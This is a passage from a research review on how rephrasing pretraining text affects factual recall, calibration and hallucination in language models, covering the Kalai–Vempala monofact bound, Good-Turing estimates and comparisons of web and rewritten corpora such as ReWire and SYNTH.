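| Study | Starting point | Surrounding text | Batch size | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | From scratch | None, only biographies | 96 | Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% |
| Chang and colleagues | OLMo checkpoints | Original training data | 2,048 | Similar final level, usually slower forgetting |
| Lee and colleagues, small batches | OLMo-2 base models | General web text | 64 | Gains lasted for about 40 exposures instead of 20 |
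| Lee and colleagues, large batches | OLMo-2 7B checkpoint | Original training data | 1,024 | Almost no difference |

The choice of test may matter as much as batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions, so a model that had only memorised the biographies word for word would fail. Chang and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the phrase ending a sentence much like those in the passages, and never had the model write an answer. Rewording could have improved retrieval in their experiment without their measurements showing it.

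The 7-billion-parameter minimum doesn't apply to every kind of fact. Zucchet and colleagues' models were far smaller and still needed varied text. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned twenty invented facts one after another. After the last fact, it correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on varied examples, and 2.9% if it had trained on repeated statements. A birthplace is probably easier to learn from varied text than the reasoning in a court opinion, so the model size an experiment needs depends on the planted facts.

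### What happens when the whole corpus is reworded

These experiments reworded the facts under test but not the text around them, and the same is true of the paraphrase models in the Hubble suite. Rephrasing a whole corpus rewords both, which none of this work tested, so applying the results to that case is an extrapolation.

Chang and colleagues' threshold depends on the number of tokens between exposures to a fact, and therefore on the fact's relative frequency. Rephrasing every document barely changes relative frequency, so facts that were too rare to learn would stay too rare. Rephrasing only some documents could make some facts frequent enough to learn and make others too rare. A planted fact with the same wording and number of exposures in both arms should end at about the same probability, unless training on rephrased text changes how fast a model forgets other facts, which Chang and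 colleagues did not test.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that plain paraphrases of the background corpus would teach its facts no better than the same number of repeats. Pretraining uses large batches, and a single fact makes up a tiny part of the text, so there is little overfitting for paraphrases to prevent. Rewrites that change a document's form should help more. NVIDIA's question-and-answer prompt produces text closer to an auxiliary view than its encyclopedia prompt does, so the two might have different effects even when they state the same facts equally often. Moonshot AI's comparison for Kimi K2 does suggest that rewording helps in larger-scale training, since rephrased text led to better factual accuracy than repeated text.

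Rephrasing the background corpus might help even with facts that nobody has reworded. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into the pretraining text, their model reached more than 85% accuracy even though each person had only one biography. Zucchet and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that giving several biographies to some people, the "celebrities", had benefits when everyone else had just one. In both cases, the model may have learned from some people how to retrieve facts about others. A background corpus full of rephrased questions and answers could likewise make even a monofact easier to retrieve.

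In a paired experiment, the model trained on rephrased text could score higher on planted facts even if both models saw identical passages stating them. If both models assign the same probability to a fact's original wording, but one answers more new questions about the fact, they differ in retrieval rather than storage.

A model that recalls facts better may also hallucinate more. In Zucchet and colleagues' models, confident errors about unknown people appeared as soon as the models learned to recall facts about known ones. If rephrased text helps a model learn to recall facts, the model may answer more questions about planted people correctly but also invent confident answers more often about people who never appear in its training text.

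## Do the calibration results hold when single mentions are multiplied?

Zucchet and colleagues' models invented universities for unknown people even though the training text contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated base model must hallucinate in this way at a rate close to the share of monofacts in its training text. The theorem requires independent mentions, and several rewrites of one document are not independent. Rephrasing may therefore not remove the reason to hallucinate, even though it gives most monofacts extra mentions.

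### A lower bound on hallucination

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. The inequality 572 < 120523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

Calibration here is about how often statements occur in text, not how often answers are right. If a model is calibrated, a statement that it generates with a probability of one in a million makes up, on average, one millionth of the statements in new text from the same source as the training text. Different wordings count as the same statement. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over meanings because calibration over words is too easy to achieve. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

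The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- Each document states at most one fact, and everything stated is true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

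Under these assumptions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

H ≥ M − C − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

H is the share of generated statements that are false, M is the monofact rate and n is the number of documents. C is the miscalibration, roughly the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other statements for the model to be calibrated. False statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to one, so the third term is usually tiny.

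The proof starts from the missing mass, the probability that the next document states a fact absent from the training text. If the missing mass is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in the training text. Almost all of these are false, and the training text gives no way to pick out the true ones, so the model hallucinates about 20% of the time.

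The missing mass can't be observed directly, but the Good-Turing method estimates it as the number of items that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size. When the items are facts, this estimate is the monofact rate. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's cryptographic work in the Second World War (Skorski, *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, 2021).

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why the monofact rate estimates how often a new document will state an unseen fact. If you set aside each document in turn and treat it as new, its fact is missing from the remaining documents only when that fact is a monofact. The share of documents whose fact is missing therefore equals the monofact rate.

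Kalai and Vempala also showed that the lower bound can't be much higher. They describe a calibrated model that spreads a total probability of M evenly over unseen statements and the rest evenly over the facts it has seen. It would be useless as a language model, but its hallucination rate is at most M.

Real models can hallucinate more than the bound requires. References to articles usually appear in many places, such as CVs and publication indexes, so their monofact rate should be low. Models still invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause.

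### Why generating is harder than judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a similar bound from a simpler task, judging whether a text is valid. Half of the test is real text, which they assume is correct, and half is errors chosen at random. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting each text to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

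Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it generates them at least 10% of the time. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 20% of real text. A calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts are too few to hold much of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of it goes to errors. The model therefore generates errors about 30% of the time, although the judge is wrong on only 15% of the test. In general,

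generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − d

where V is the number of valid texts and d measures miscalibration at the threshold.

A model can't judge whether an arbitrary fact is true without the relevant training text. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it can't distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

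They also explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model puts too much or too little probability on the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its prediction error. Pretraining minimises that error, so it should remove the mismatch. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this explanation, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

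The 2025 version of the bound covers questions and replies of "I don't know", but it needs a lot of data. One of its correction terms is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is 0.90 for 10,000 examples and 0.015 for 100 million. An experiment with tens of thousands of planted statements could check whether hallucination rises with the monofact rate, but it could hardly test the bound itself because the correction term would be so large.

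### Ten thousand mentions become fifty thousand

Suppose 10,000 independent documents state one fact each, and 2,000 of the facts occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that a new document states a fact none of the 10,000 contains, is 2,000/10,000, or 0.20.

A developer now rephrases every document four times and keeps the originals. If every rewrite retains its fact, the corpus has 50,000 mentions, and every fact occurs at least five times.

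| What is counted | Facts counted once | Total | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the web text | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| Mentions in the web text and rewrites | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Source documents, with or without rewrites | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |

The generator only rewrote the documents it was given, so the next independent document is still as likely as before to state an unfamiliar fact. An estimate of zero would be wrong, because it would mean that new documents never state unfamiliar facts.

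The naive count fails because setting aside one mention no longer simulates drawing a new document. If the mention comes from the ferry-house post, four other versions of the post remain in the corpus, and they still contain Torvald's name. Pananjady and colleagues describe the same failure in a sequence where each item usually repeats the one before it. In their example, the missing mass is at least 75% on average, while the Good-Turing estimate can be close to zero. They correct the estimate by setting aside an item's neighbours along with the item. For rephrased text, the equivalent is to set aside a source document with all its rewrites, which gives 0.20 again.

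In practice, the naive estimate would be low but not zero, because rewrites lose facts. Wang and colleagues found that four WRAP-style rewrites together preserved 73% of the facts in an article. At that rate, 540 of the 2,000 monofacts would appear in no rewrite, so they would still occur only once. The naive estimate would be between 1% and 3%, depending on how many rewrites retain each of the other facts.

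Selective rephrasing changes the distribution that the training text comes from. Suppose the developer rephrases only half of the documents, and these contain 500 of the 2,000 monofacts. Counting sources still gives an estimated missing mass of 0.20 for a new web document. But the model trains on 30,000 mentions, and 4,000 of them state facts from a single source, a share of 0.13. This share estimates the missing mass for new text that has gone through the same selective pipeline. Researchers should report both figures, because the theorem measures calibration against the distribution of the training text.

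Even with the correct count, the theorem allows rephrasing to change the hallucination rate. In the example, if false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one and δ is 1%, the last two terms of the bound come to about 0.06. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate at least 14% of the time. If a model trained on the rewrites hallucinated only 5% of the time, its miscalibration would have to be at least 0.09. Repeated exposure might cause this miscalibration by making the model concentrate on the facts it has seen. A paired experiment should measure both hallucination and miscalibration.

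### What happened when experimenters repeated some examples

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, were the first to test how the three quantities in the theorem relate in practice. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it, and trained them on film facts in a fixed format of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A model hallucinated when it generated a combination that wasn't in the database, such as a real film with the wrong director.

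Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate by copying each fact a random number of times and drawing 10,000 training examples from the resulting pool. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which allowed hallucination to stay far below the monofact rate.

They then gave some training statements extra weight by counting their word pairs one extra time. Doing this for just 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases and raised miscalibration. The effect was strongest when the monofact rate was high. It disappeared when they gave every statement the extra count, because a bigram model depends only on relative counts.

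This last result supports counting sources, because doubling every statement would reduce a naive monofact count to zero without changing the bigram model or its hallucination rate. Another pass over the same text does change a neural network's parameters, though, and rewrites also add word patterns that exact copies don't.

Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four small neural models on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each. They used monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to less hallucination. In further runs, they repeated a small share of the biographies up to ten times, either early or late in training. The results depended on the type of model:

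| Model | Effect of early repetition on hallucination | Effect of late repetition on hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or none | Lower |
| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | Lower, by 8–10% | Higher |

In one run, Miao and Kearns trained T5-small on data with a monofact rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. The error rate on direct questions levelled off at roughly its earlier value. Without the repetition, that error rate kept falling slowly, but hallucination stayed higher. They also report cuts in hallucination of up to 62% in settings that needed 2.5 times the baseline computation.

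The GPT-2 results are much weaker, and they are more relevant to current language models, most of which are also decoder-only. Repeating examples both early and late did not reduce hallucination in any of the four models. All of these runs also used fine-tuning on a narrow set of biographies, so they show little about how large the effect would be in pretraining.

A drop in hallucination doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more facts. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models generated freely, so a model can score better by writing mostly about the people who appear most often in its training data. They warn that repetition may bias models towards the repeated facts. Someone who asks about Niels Torvald doesn't benefit if the model has only become more likely to write about other people.

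NVIDIA's selective pipeline also repeats some facts more than others. If Miao and Kearns's results carry over, selective rephrasing should reduce false statements in free generation but worsen calibration. Rephrasing every document equally should have a smaller effect, although the extra training could still make the model overconfident. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found that repeated training increased calibration error in models that propose new materials and DNA sequences (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*).

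Miscalibration doesn't always reduce hallucination, either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a training method that limits how much any one document can affect a model. Models trained this way were less well calibrated and hallucinated more. The theorem allows for this, because C only lowers the minimum rate. A model that puts too much probability on familiar facts can hallucinate less than the monofact rate, but one that puts too much on unseen statements will probably hallucinate more.

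### Does the theorem apply to real models?

Real training text breaks most of the assumptions behind Kalai and Vempala's result, because pages copy one another, contain many facts and are sometimes wrong. They reply that their result shows hallucination arising even under ideal conditions, and that errors in the data should make it worse. This is convincing for errors but less convincing for the other differences, since they concede that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum hallucination rate.

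Regularity is a more serious problem. Many facts are partly predictable, as a person's country is from their name, so some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under the original assumptions, a model would almost never make a discovery, meaning a true statement it hasn't seen. They add a group of plausible unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is 50%, about half of the statements the model generates from this group are true. A higher monofact rate then leads to more discoveries as well as more hallucinations, and their models did make more discoveries when trained on data with more monofacts.

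The size of the guarantee also depends on regularity. The theorem assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that they have equal expected frequencies. Without the second assumption, the term 3e^(−s)/δ must be multiplied by the number of documents. In the example with 10,000 documents, it grows from 0.0003 to 3, and because the bound subtracts this term, it no longer guarantees anything. *Innovation* (2026) makes the same point about large corpora and offers complementary lower bounds. Planted facts avoid much of this difficulty because experimenters can choose the attributes at random.

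Calibration over meanings is also hard to measure, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every wording of a statement, which is intractable for many models. Kalai and Vempala suggest testing the theory on synthetic facts that have one standard description. This would work for planted facts in a web-only arm. In a rephrased arm, the varied wording is part of the treatment, so an experiment might instead compare the probabilities of short answers, such as a name or a year.

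Finally, the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable for the models people mostly use, which developers have tuned after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. The theorem is therefore best tested on base models, before tuning changes how often they abstain.

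### What if the generator removes hedges?

The example has so far assumed that rewrites preserve each claim as the writer made it, but the ferry-house rewrites turned "grandad always said" into a plain statement. This can break Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all training text is true. If the grandfather got the year wrong, the original is still true because he did say that Torvald built the house in 1874, but the rewrite is false because it states the year as fact.

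Removing outright admissions of ignorance raises the rate of single mentions in Kalai and colleagues' theory. They calculate this rate by counting the questions that receive exactly one answer in the training text, ignoring replies of "I don't know", and dividing by the total number of examples. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 documents say only that the writer doesn't know someone's birthday, and 2,000 birthdays appear exactly once. The rate is 2,000/10,000, or 0.20. A generator that selects useful facts might drop the 3,000 documents. If the developer trains on one rewrite of each of the others, the rate rises to 2,000/7,000, or 0.29. The training text still contains all the birthdays, but it no longer has examples of people admitting that they don't know one.

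Hedged claims are harder to analyse because they still give an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging as a way to signal uncertainty but leave it out of their mathematics. A generator that removes hedges may make the trained model overconfident about the claims that were hedged, but this is a hypothesis and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Suppose web writers tell 100 family stories about old buildings, all with hedges, and 70 of the stories give the right year. A model trained on the originals could learn that phrases like "grandad always said" often come before mistakes, and give those years less probability. A model trained on several rewrites of each story that leave out the hedges can't learn this. If it gives the stated years an average probability of 95%, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

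The hypothesis could easily be wrong. A base model might learn to write hedges in the right kind of text without becoming less certain of the year when asked directly. Writers also hedge according to what they know, which may not match what the model knows. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations. Keeping hedges is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, though it could still reduce overconfidence. The pipeline behind *It's All Training* goes further and adds uncertainty markers to the training text.

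To test the hypothesis, researchers could rewrite the same documents twice, once with an instruction to preserve hedges and once with an instruction to remove them. Each planted claim should appear equally often in both versions, since repetition alone may cause overconfidence. The documents should include both hedged and plain claims, with the hedged ones wrong more often. Other documents must give the correct values for some of the planted claims, or the model can't learn that hedged claims are less reliable. If the hypothesis is right, removing hedges should increase overconfidence about the originally hedged claims and have little effect on the plain ones.

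## What have comparisons of web and rephrased corpora shown about factual accuracy?

Models trained on a mix of web text and rewritten web text usually score higher on tests of factual knowledge than models trained on web text alone. The gains are mostly small, and the two kinds of text rarely came from the same documents. Only one of these studies counted false statements, and that test did not include the study's matched web models.

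Two models can have the same accuracy but make different numbers of false statements. Suppose models A and B each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets the other 60 wrong, while model B gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 40. Model A has made three times as many false statements. Multiple-choice tests can't show this difference, because the scoring always takes one of the options as the model's answer.

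### Scores on knowledge tests

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe ReWire, a method for using the web pages that quality filters normally discard. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite every document in a large pool of web text by working out what the document was for, planning an improved version and then writing it. One classifier selected the best 10% of the rewrites, and another selected the best 10% of the original pages.

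Nguyen and colleagues then compared two training conditions with the same architecture, settings and token budget. One used only the selected web pages, and the other used equal amounts of web pages and rewrites.

| Model size | Training text | World knowledge | TruthfulQA, single choice | TruthfulQA, probability of true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Web | 0.440 | 0.185 | 0.324 |
| 3 billion | Web and rewrites | 0.457 | 0.213 | 0.355 |
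| 7 billion | Web | 0.513 | 0.234 | 0.361 |
| 7 billion | Web and rewrites | 0.543 | 0.266 | 0.406 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The world-knowledge score combines seven tests, including TriviaQA (quiz questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects). The 3-billion-parameter models were trained on 56 billion tokens. The larger models were trained on either 138 or 276 billion, and Nguyen and colleagues do not state which of the two amounts these scores come from.

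MMLU may account for much of the gain in the world-knowledge score. With 138 billion tokens, adding rewrites raised the larger model's MMLU accuracy from 32.6% to 44.7%. If the score weights its seven tests equally, this increase would account for 0.017 of the 0.030 gain. With 276 billion tokens, MMLU would contribute about 0.010. Recall of quiz answers may therefore have improved less than the combined score did.

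Niklaus and colleagues report scores on individual tests for their rephrasing experiments. In most runs, half of the 21 billion training tokens came from FineWeb-HQ, the most educational part of a large web corpus, and the other half were rewrites of text from the same corpus. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, wrote the rewrites. The control trained on FineWeb-HQ alone. The table shows scores on TriviaQA, MMLU and ARC, a school science test. The scores aren't simple percentages of correct answers, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

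| Training text | TriviaQA | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 11.62 | 17.31 | 12.15 |
| Web and encyclopedia passages | 11.77 | 19.46 | 13.52 |
| Web and knowledge lists | 11.52 | 19.96 | 14.06 |
| Web and question-and-answer pairs | 12.03 | 21.56 | 13.58 |
| Web and FAQs | 13.46 | 21.57 | 14.22 |
| Web and tutorials | 14.42 | 21.34 | 14.11 |
| Web and maths problems | 14.50 | 20.73 | 14.37 |
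| Web and tables | 15.45 | 22.76 | 14.66 |

All seven styles raised the ARC and MMLU scores, but encyclopedia passages, knowledge lists and question-and-answer pairs barely changed the TriviaQA score. Niklaus and colleagues repeated some runs with new seeds and found that the average over all twelve benchmarks varied by 0.16 to 0.49. A single benchmark probably varies more, so these small TriviaQA differences could be chance. The gain of almost four points from tables is less likely to be chance.

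The average over all twelve benchmarks, however, rose from 11.82 to 14.58 with question-and-answer pairs, the best result for any prompt from earlier work. About half of that rise came from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which the model looks for the answer in a passage it has been given, so a model can improve at it without knowing more facts.

### Where the gains might come from

In the ReWire experiment, the mixed arm drew on more documents than the web arm, since about 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that weren't in the web arm. At 3 billion parameters, both arms trained on the same total number of tokens, but the web arm went through 14 billion tokens about four times, while the mixed arm went through 28 billion about twice. The mixed arm therefore covered a wider range of facts.

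Nguyen and colleagues partly controlled for this by training another model on web pages from a pool twice as large. At 7 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, doubling the pool raised MMLU accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, and adding rewrites raised it by 12.1 points. At 276 billion tokens, the gains were 4.6 and 7.3 points, respectively. Much of the benefit of rewrites in the 276-billion-token run could therefore have come from having more text. Nguyen and colleagues did not report world-knowledge or TruthfulQA scores for this control.

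The generator may also have supplied some of the facts. One printed sample starts from a spam page of unrelated words and phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama 3.3 rewrote it as a clear guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into OneNote. The page supplied little more than the topic, so the instructions must have come from the model. In another sample, which Nguyen and colleagues present as close to its original, the rewrite adds that bloodless surgery reduces the risk of complications from transfusions.

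ReWire therefore goes beyond rephrasing, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the method could put more false statements into the training text, and suggest that future work filter the rewrites for truth. Their benchmark gains make widespread damage unlikely but don't show how many of the added statements were false.

Niklaus and colleagues tested whether larger generators produce better training text, as would be expected if the generator's knowledge were the main source of the gains. They used the maths prompt with five sizes of Gemma 3. The TriviaQA score rose from 12.70 with a 270-million-parameter generator to 14.50 with 1 billion parameters, but was only 13.79 with 27 billion. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that stronger generators did not write more useful auxiliary views.

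However, ReWire's prompt invites the generator to add new facts, whereas a prompt that asks for a word problem leaves little room for them. When Niklaus and colleagues gave ReWire's prompt to the 1-billion-parameter generator, the TriviaQA score was 11.93, hardly better than the web control. Their average over all benchmarks rose when they used the same prompt with a 4-billion-parameter generator. They think this is because small models struggle with the prompt's complicated instructions, but their results can't rule out the larger generator's extra knowledge as the explanation.

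Rewrites can also raise a test score by resembling the test. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's question-and-answer documents, and it scored 38.0% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. The model trained on filtered web text scored 25.1%, and one trained on web text with NVIDIA's encyclopedia-style rewrites scored 25.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the questions helped because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and NVIDIA's prompt asks for some multiple-choice questions. The model may have learned how to choose an option as well as more facts.

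A more direct risk is that the training text contains the test questions. Niklaus and colleagues found word sequences shared with the benchmarks in 735 documents per billion tokens of rephrased text, compared with 841 in the web source. That is reassuring about exact copies, but this kind of search would miss reworded questions.

### The same prompt on different corpora

The closest results to paired runs come from comparing web text with a mix in which both the web half and the rewritten half come from the same corpus. Niklaus and colleagues did this for three web corpora, always using the tutorial prompt:

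| Source of both halves | TriviaQA, web only | TriviaQA, web and tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, most educational pages | 11.62 | 14.42 |
| DCLM, a filtered web corpus | 13.76 | 14.36 |
| FineWeb, least educational pages | 10.83 | 10.19 |

The gain was almost three points on the first corpus, less than one on DCLM, and slightly negative on the least educational pages. A result from one web corpus may therefore not hold for another, even with the same prompt. The average TriviaQA score for the four newer prompts (maths, FAQ, table and tutorial) also varied by generator, from 13.30 to 16.80 across six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

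Even these runs don't isolate the effect of rewording. They shared a corpus and a token budget, but Niklaus and colleagues did not match them document by document. When a prompt produced too little text, they repeated some of the rewrites to reach the target, which gave the facts in those rewrites extra exposures.

The original web text also seems to add something the rewrites lack. Without it, the TriviaQA score fell from 15.45 to 12.00 for tables and from 13.46 to 11.11 for FAQs, close to the score for web text alone. The score for maths problems barely fell. A model trained only on ReWire's text scored 11.60, below the 13.76 for DCLM, which comes from the same pool of web pages. One possible reason is that rewrites drop minor facts, as Wang and colleagues found, and the originals restore them.

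Moonshot AI's comparison of rephrased and repeated text for Kimi K2 tests the effect of wording more directly. However, it measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and a higher score there doesn't show whether the model gave fewer wrong answers or just declined less often.

Kang and colleagues ran some of the most systematic comparisons, but their main measure was prediction error on held-out text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on unfiltered web text, on rephrased text made from it, and on mixtures of the two. At larger token budgets, a mix with one-third rephrased text reached a given prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Prediction error averages over every token, and only a small share of tokens are names, dates or other facts, so a model can reduce it considerably by getting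 better at grammar and style.

### SYNTH and its matched web models

SYNTH, the corpus used in *It's All Training*, contains no web text. A fine-tuned model wrote questions about passages from selected Wikipedia articles, and another used the passages to write a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The PleIAs team added arithmetic, creative writing, editing tasks and multiple-choice questions. The corpus contains almost 80 billion tokens of text that already looks like conversations with an assistant.

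The table compares the team's 600-million-parameter SYNTH model with the two matched models trained on web-derived text. Each trained on about 158 billion tokens. The results are averages over 22 multiple-choice tests and eight open-ended ones.

| Training text | Passes over the text | Tuning after pretraining | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | About 2 | None | 42.2% | 24.3% |
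| FineWiki (English Wikipedia) | About 17 | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| FinePDFs-Edu (educational PDFs) | About 1.2 | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The gaps are large, but the models also differed greatly in how often they trained on a given fact. After two passes over the corpus, the SYNTH model had trained on roughly 200 questions and answers per selected passage. The FineWiki model trained on each article about 17 times, and its corpus covered all of English Wikipedia. For most of the selected articles, SYNTH covers only the introduction. A fact in one of those introductions was therefore far more frequent in SYNTH than in FineWiki, while any other fact was much rarer in SYNTH or missing from it.

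The models also differed in tuning. Neither web model could give valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the team tuned them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions for MMLU. These examples had no reasoning traces, while the SYNTH model writes a trace before it answers. Even after tuning, the web models averaged about 25%, roughly the score from guessing among four options.

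*It's All Training* concludes from the remaining gap that SYNTH's advantage goes beyond format. But a score no better than guessing reveals very little about what a model knows. The web models may have known few of the answers, or may have been unable to use what they knew in that kind of test.

The open-ended average is also hard to interpret. Five of its eight tests measure factual recall, and the SYNTH model averaged 13.6% on them. It averaged 42.0% on the other three, which are a test of nuclear engineering knowledge and reasoning, a test that uses supplied text, and TruthfulQA. The published results for the web models give overall averages without these individual scores, so most of SYNTH's lead could come from the three tests that don't measure recall.

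Niklaus and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model on SYNTH. It scored 6.07 on TriviaQA, well below the 11.62 it scored when trained on FineWeb-HQ. They gave the model three worked examples and a text to continue, a format closer to web text than to SYNTH. The PleIAs team used a chat format and prompted its model to begin with a reasoning trace like those in its training data. Each test format suited a different kind of training text, and the runs also differed in size and length.

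The cleanest comparison in *It's All Training* is between SYNTH with and without its reasoning traces, and doesn't involve web text. Both runs used the same model, examples, tokens, steps and training seed. Without the traces, the TruthfulQA score fell from 42.6% to 33.5%, but average factual recall changed by only half a percentage point. Each version was run only once, but the result suggests that a model can become more likely to accept misconceptions without recalling fewer facts, so the two need to be measured separately.

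### Counting false statements

The PleIAs team also tested how often models make false claims when they write freely. They asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects of articles used for SYNTH. Another language model split each answer into single claims and compared them with the article. A claim could be supported (S), contradicted (C) or inconclusive (I). The team reported two scores:

precision = S / (S + C)

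overall score = S / (S + C + I)

The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model reached a precision of 79.3%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of similar size. The team's largest model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, reached 81.7%. Two web-trained models of the same type had slightly higher precision, at 82.6% and 82.9%, but lower overall scores, at 33.4% and 38.3% compared with 46.3% for the team's model.

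The overall score favours models trained on SYNTH because true claims that the article doesn't mention count as inconclusive and lower the score. A model trained on questions about that article is more likely than a web-trained model to stay within its contents.

This test did not include the matched FineWiki and FinePDFs-Edu models. All the comparison models came from other developers, so the precision results can't show whether the synthetic text caused the gains.

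To test models on unfamiliar subjects, the team chose 600 good-quality Wikipedia articles that were not among SYNTH's sources. They compared their mixture-of-experts model with OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about 1 billion parameters at a time. The claim counts in the table are averages over all 600 subjects and exclude answers in which the model abstained.

| Measure | SYNTH model | OLMoE |
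|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 67% | 7% |
| Precision of attempted answers | 62% | 81% |
| Supported claims per subject | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| Contradicted claims per subject | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Which model looks more accurate depends on the measure. The SYNTH model made about a quarter as many contradicted claims as OLMoE, because it abstained often and wrote shorter answers. But of its claims that the article either supported or contradicted, 38% were wrong, twice OLMoE's rate. It also gave far less information that was correct.

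The new subjects were outside SYNTH, but OLMoE had trained on about 5 trillion tokens of web-derived text, which probably covered many of them. Its precision was almost the same as on the original 500 subjects, which suggests that it knew something about most of the new ones. The gap between 67% and 7% therefore doesn't show that web text makes a model overconfident about things it has never seen.

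The abstentions can't be credited to rewriting either, because the team deliberately included queries that call for a refusal, correction or hedge. Half of these queries were questions with a negative result, and the rest were absurd or ambiguous. A developer could add similar examples to a web corpus. The team did not train a model without them, so it is unknown how much of the 67% they explain.

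It is more informative to compare the SYNTH model's answers on subjects it had trained on with its answers on other subjects. It abstained on 20% of the trained subjects and 67% of the others, and the precision of its attempted answers fell from 82% to 62%. It often detected that a subject was unfamiliar but invented details in many of the remaining answers, much as Zucchet and colleagues' far smaller models did.

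SYNTH's reasoning traces also provide some evidence about calibration, because they contain symbols that mark a claim as certain or uncertain. When most of the symbols in a trace signalled certainty, 50% of the mixture-of-experts model's claims were supported on average, compared with 41% when most signalled uncertainty. The figures for the 600-million-parameter model were 44% and 40%, and a 56-million-parameter model showed no difference. The symbols carry some information, but they aren't probabilities, and the web models had no equivalent for comparison.

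### Which results bear on hallucination?

| Comparison | Held equal | Main difference besides wording | Does it count false statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Architecture, settings, tokens | More source documents, facts added by the generator | No |
| Niklaus and colleagues, same-corpus runs | Architecture, settings, tokens, corpus | Documents not matched one by one | No |
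| *It's All Training*, matched runs | Architecture, tokenizer, steps | Facts covered, reasoning traces, tuning | Only correct answers reported |
| *It's All Training*, precision test | Questions and scoring | Almost everything about the models | Yes |

The gains in benchmark accuracy still provide some evidence about hallucination, because base models rarely abstain. A model that answers more TriviaQA questions correctly therefore probably gives fewer wrong answers. The results from Nguyen and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues are thus weak evidence that adding rewritten text can reduce errors on common quiz questions. TruthfulQA adds evidence about misconceptions, which are only one kind of false statement.

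None of these benchmarks tests what a model does when asked about something that was never in its training text, such as who built an invented ferry house. A model could do better on TriviaQA and still make up more answers to questions like this. Only the precision test comes close, and it has no matched model trained on web text for comparison.

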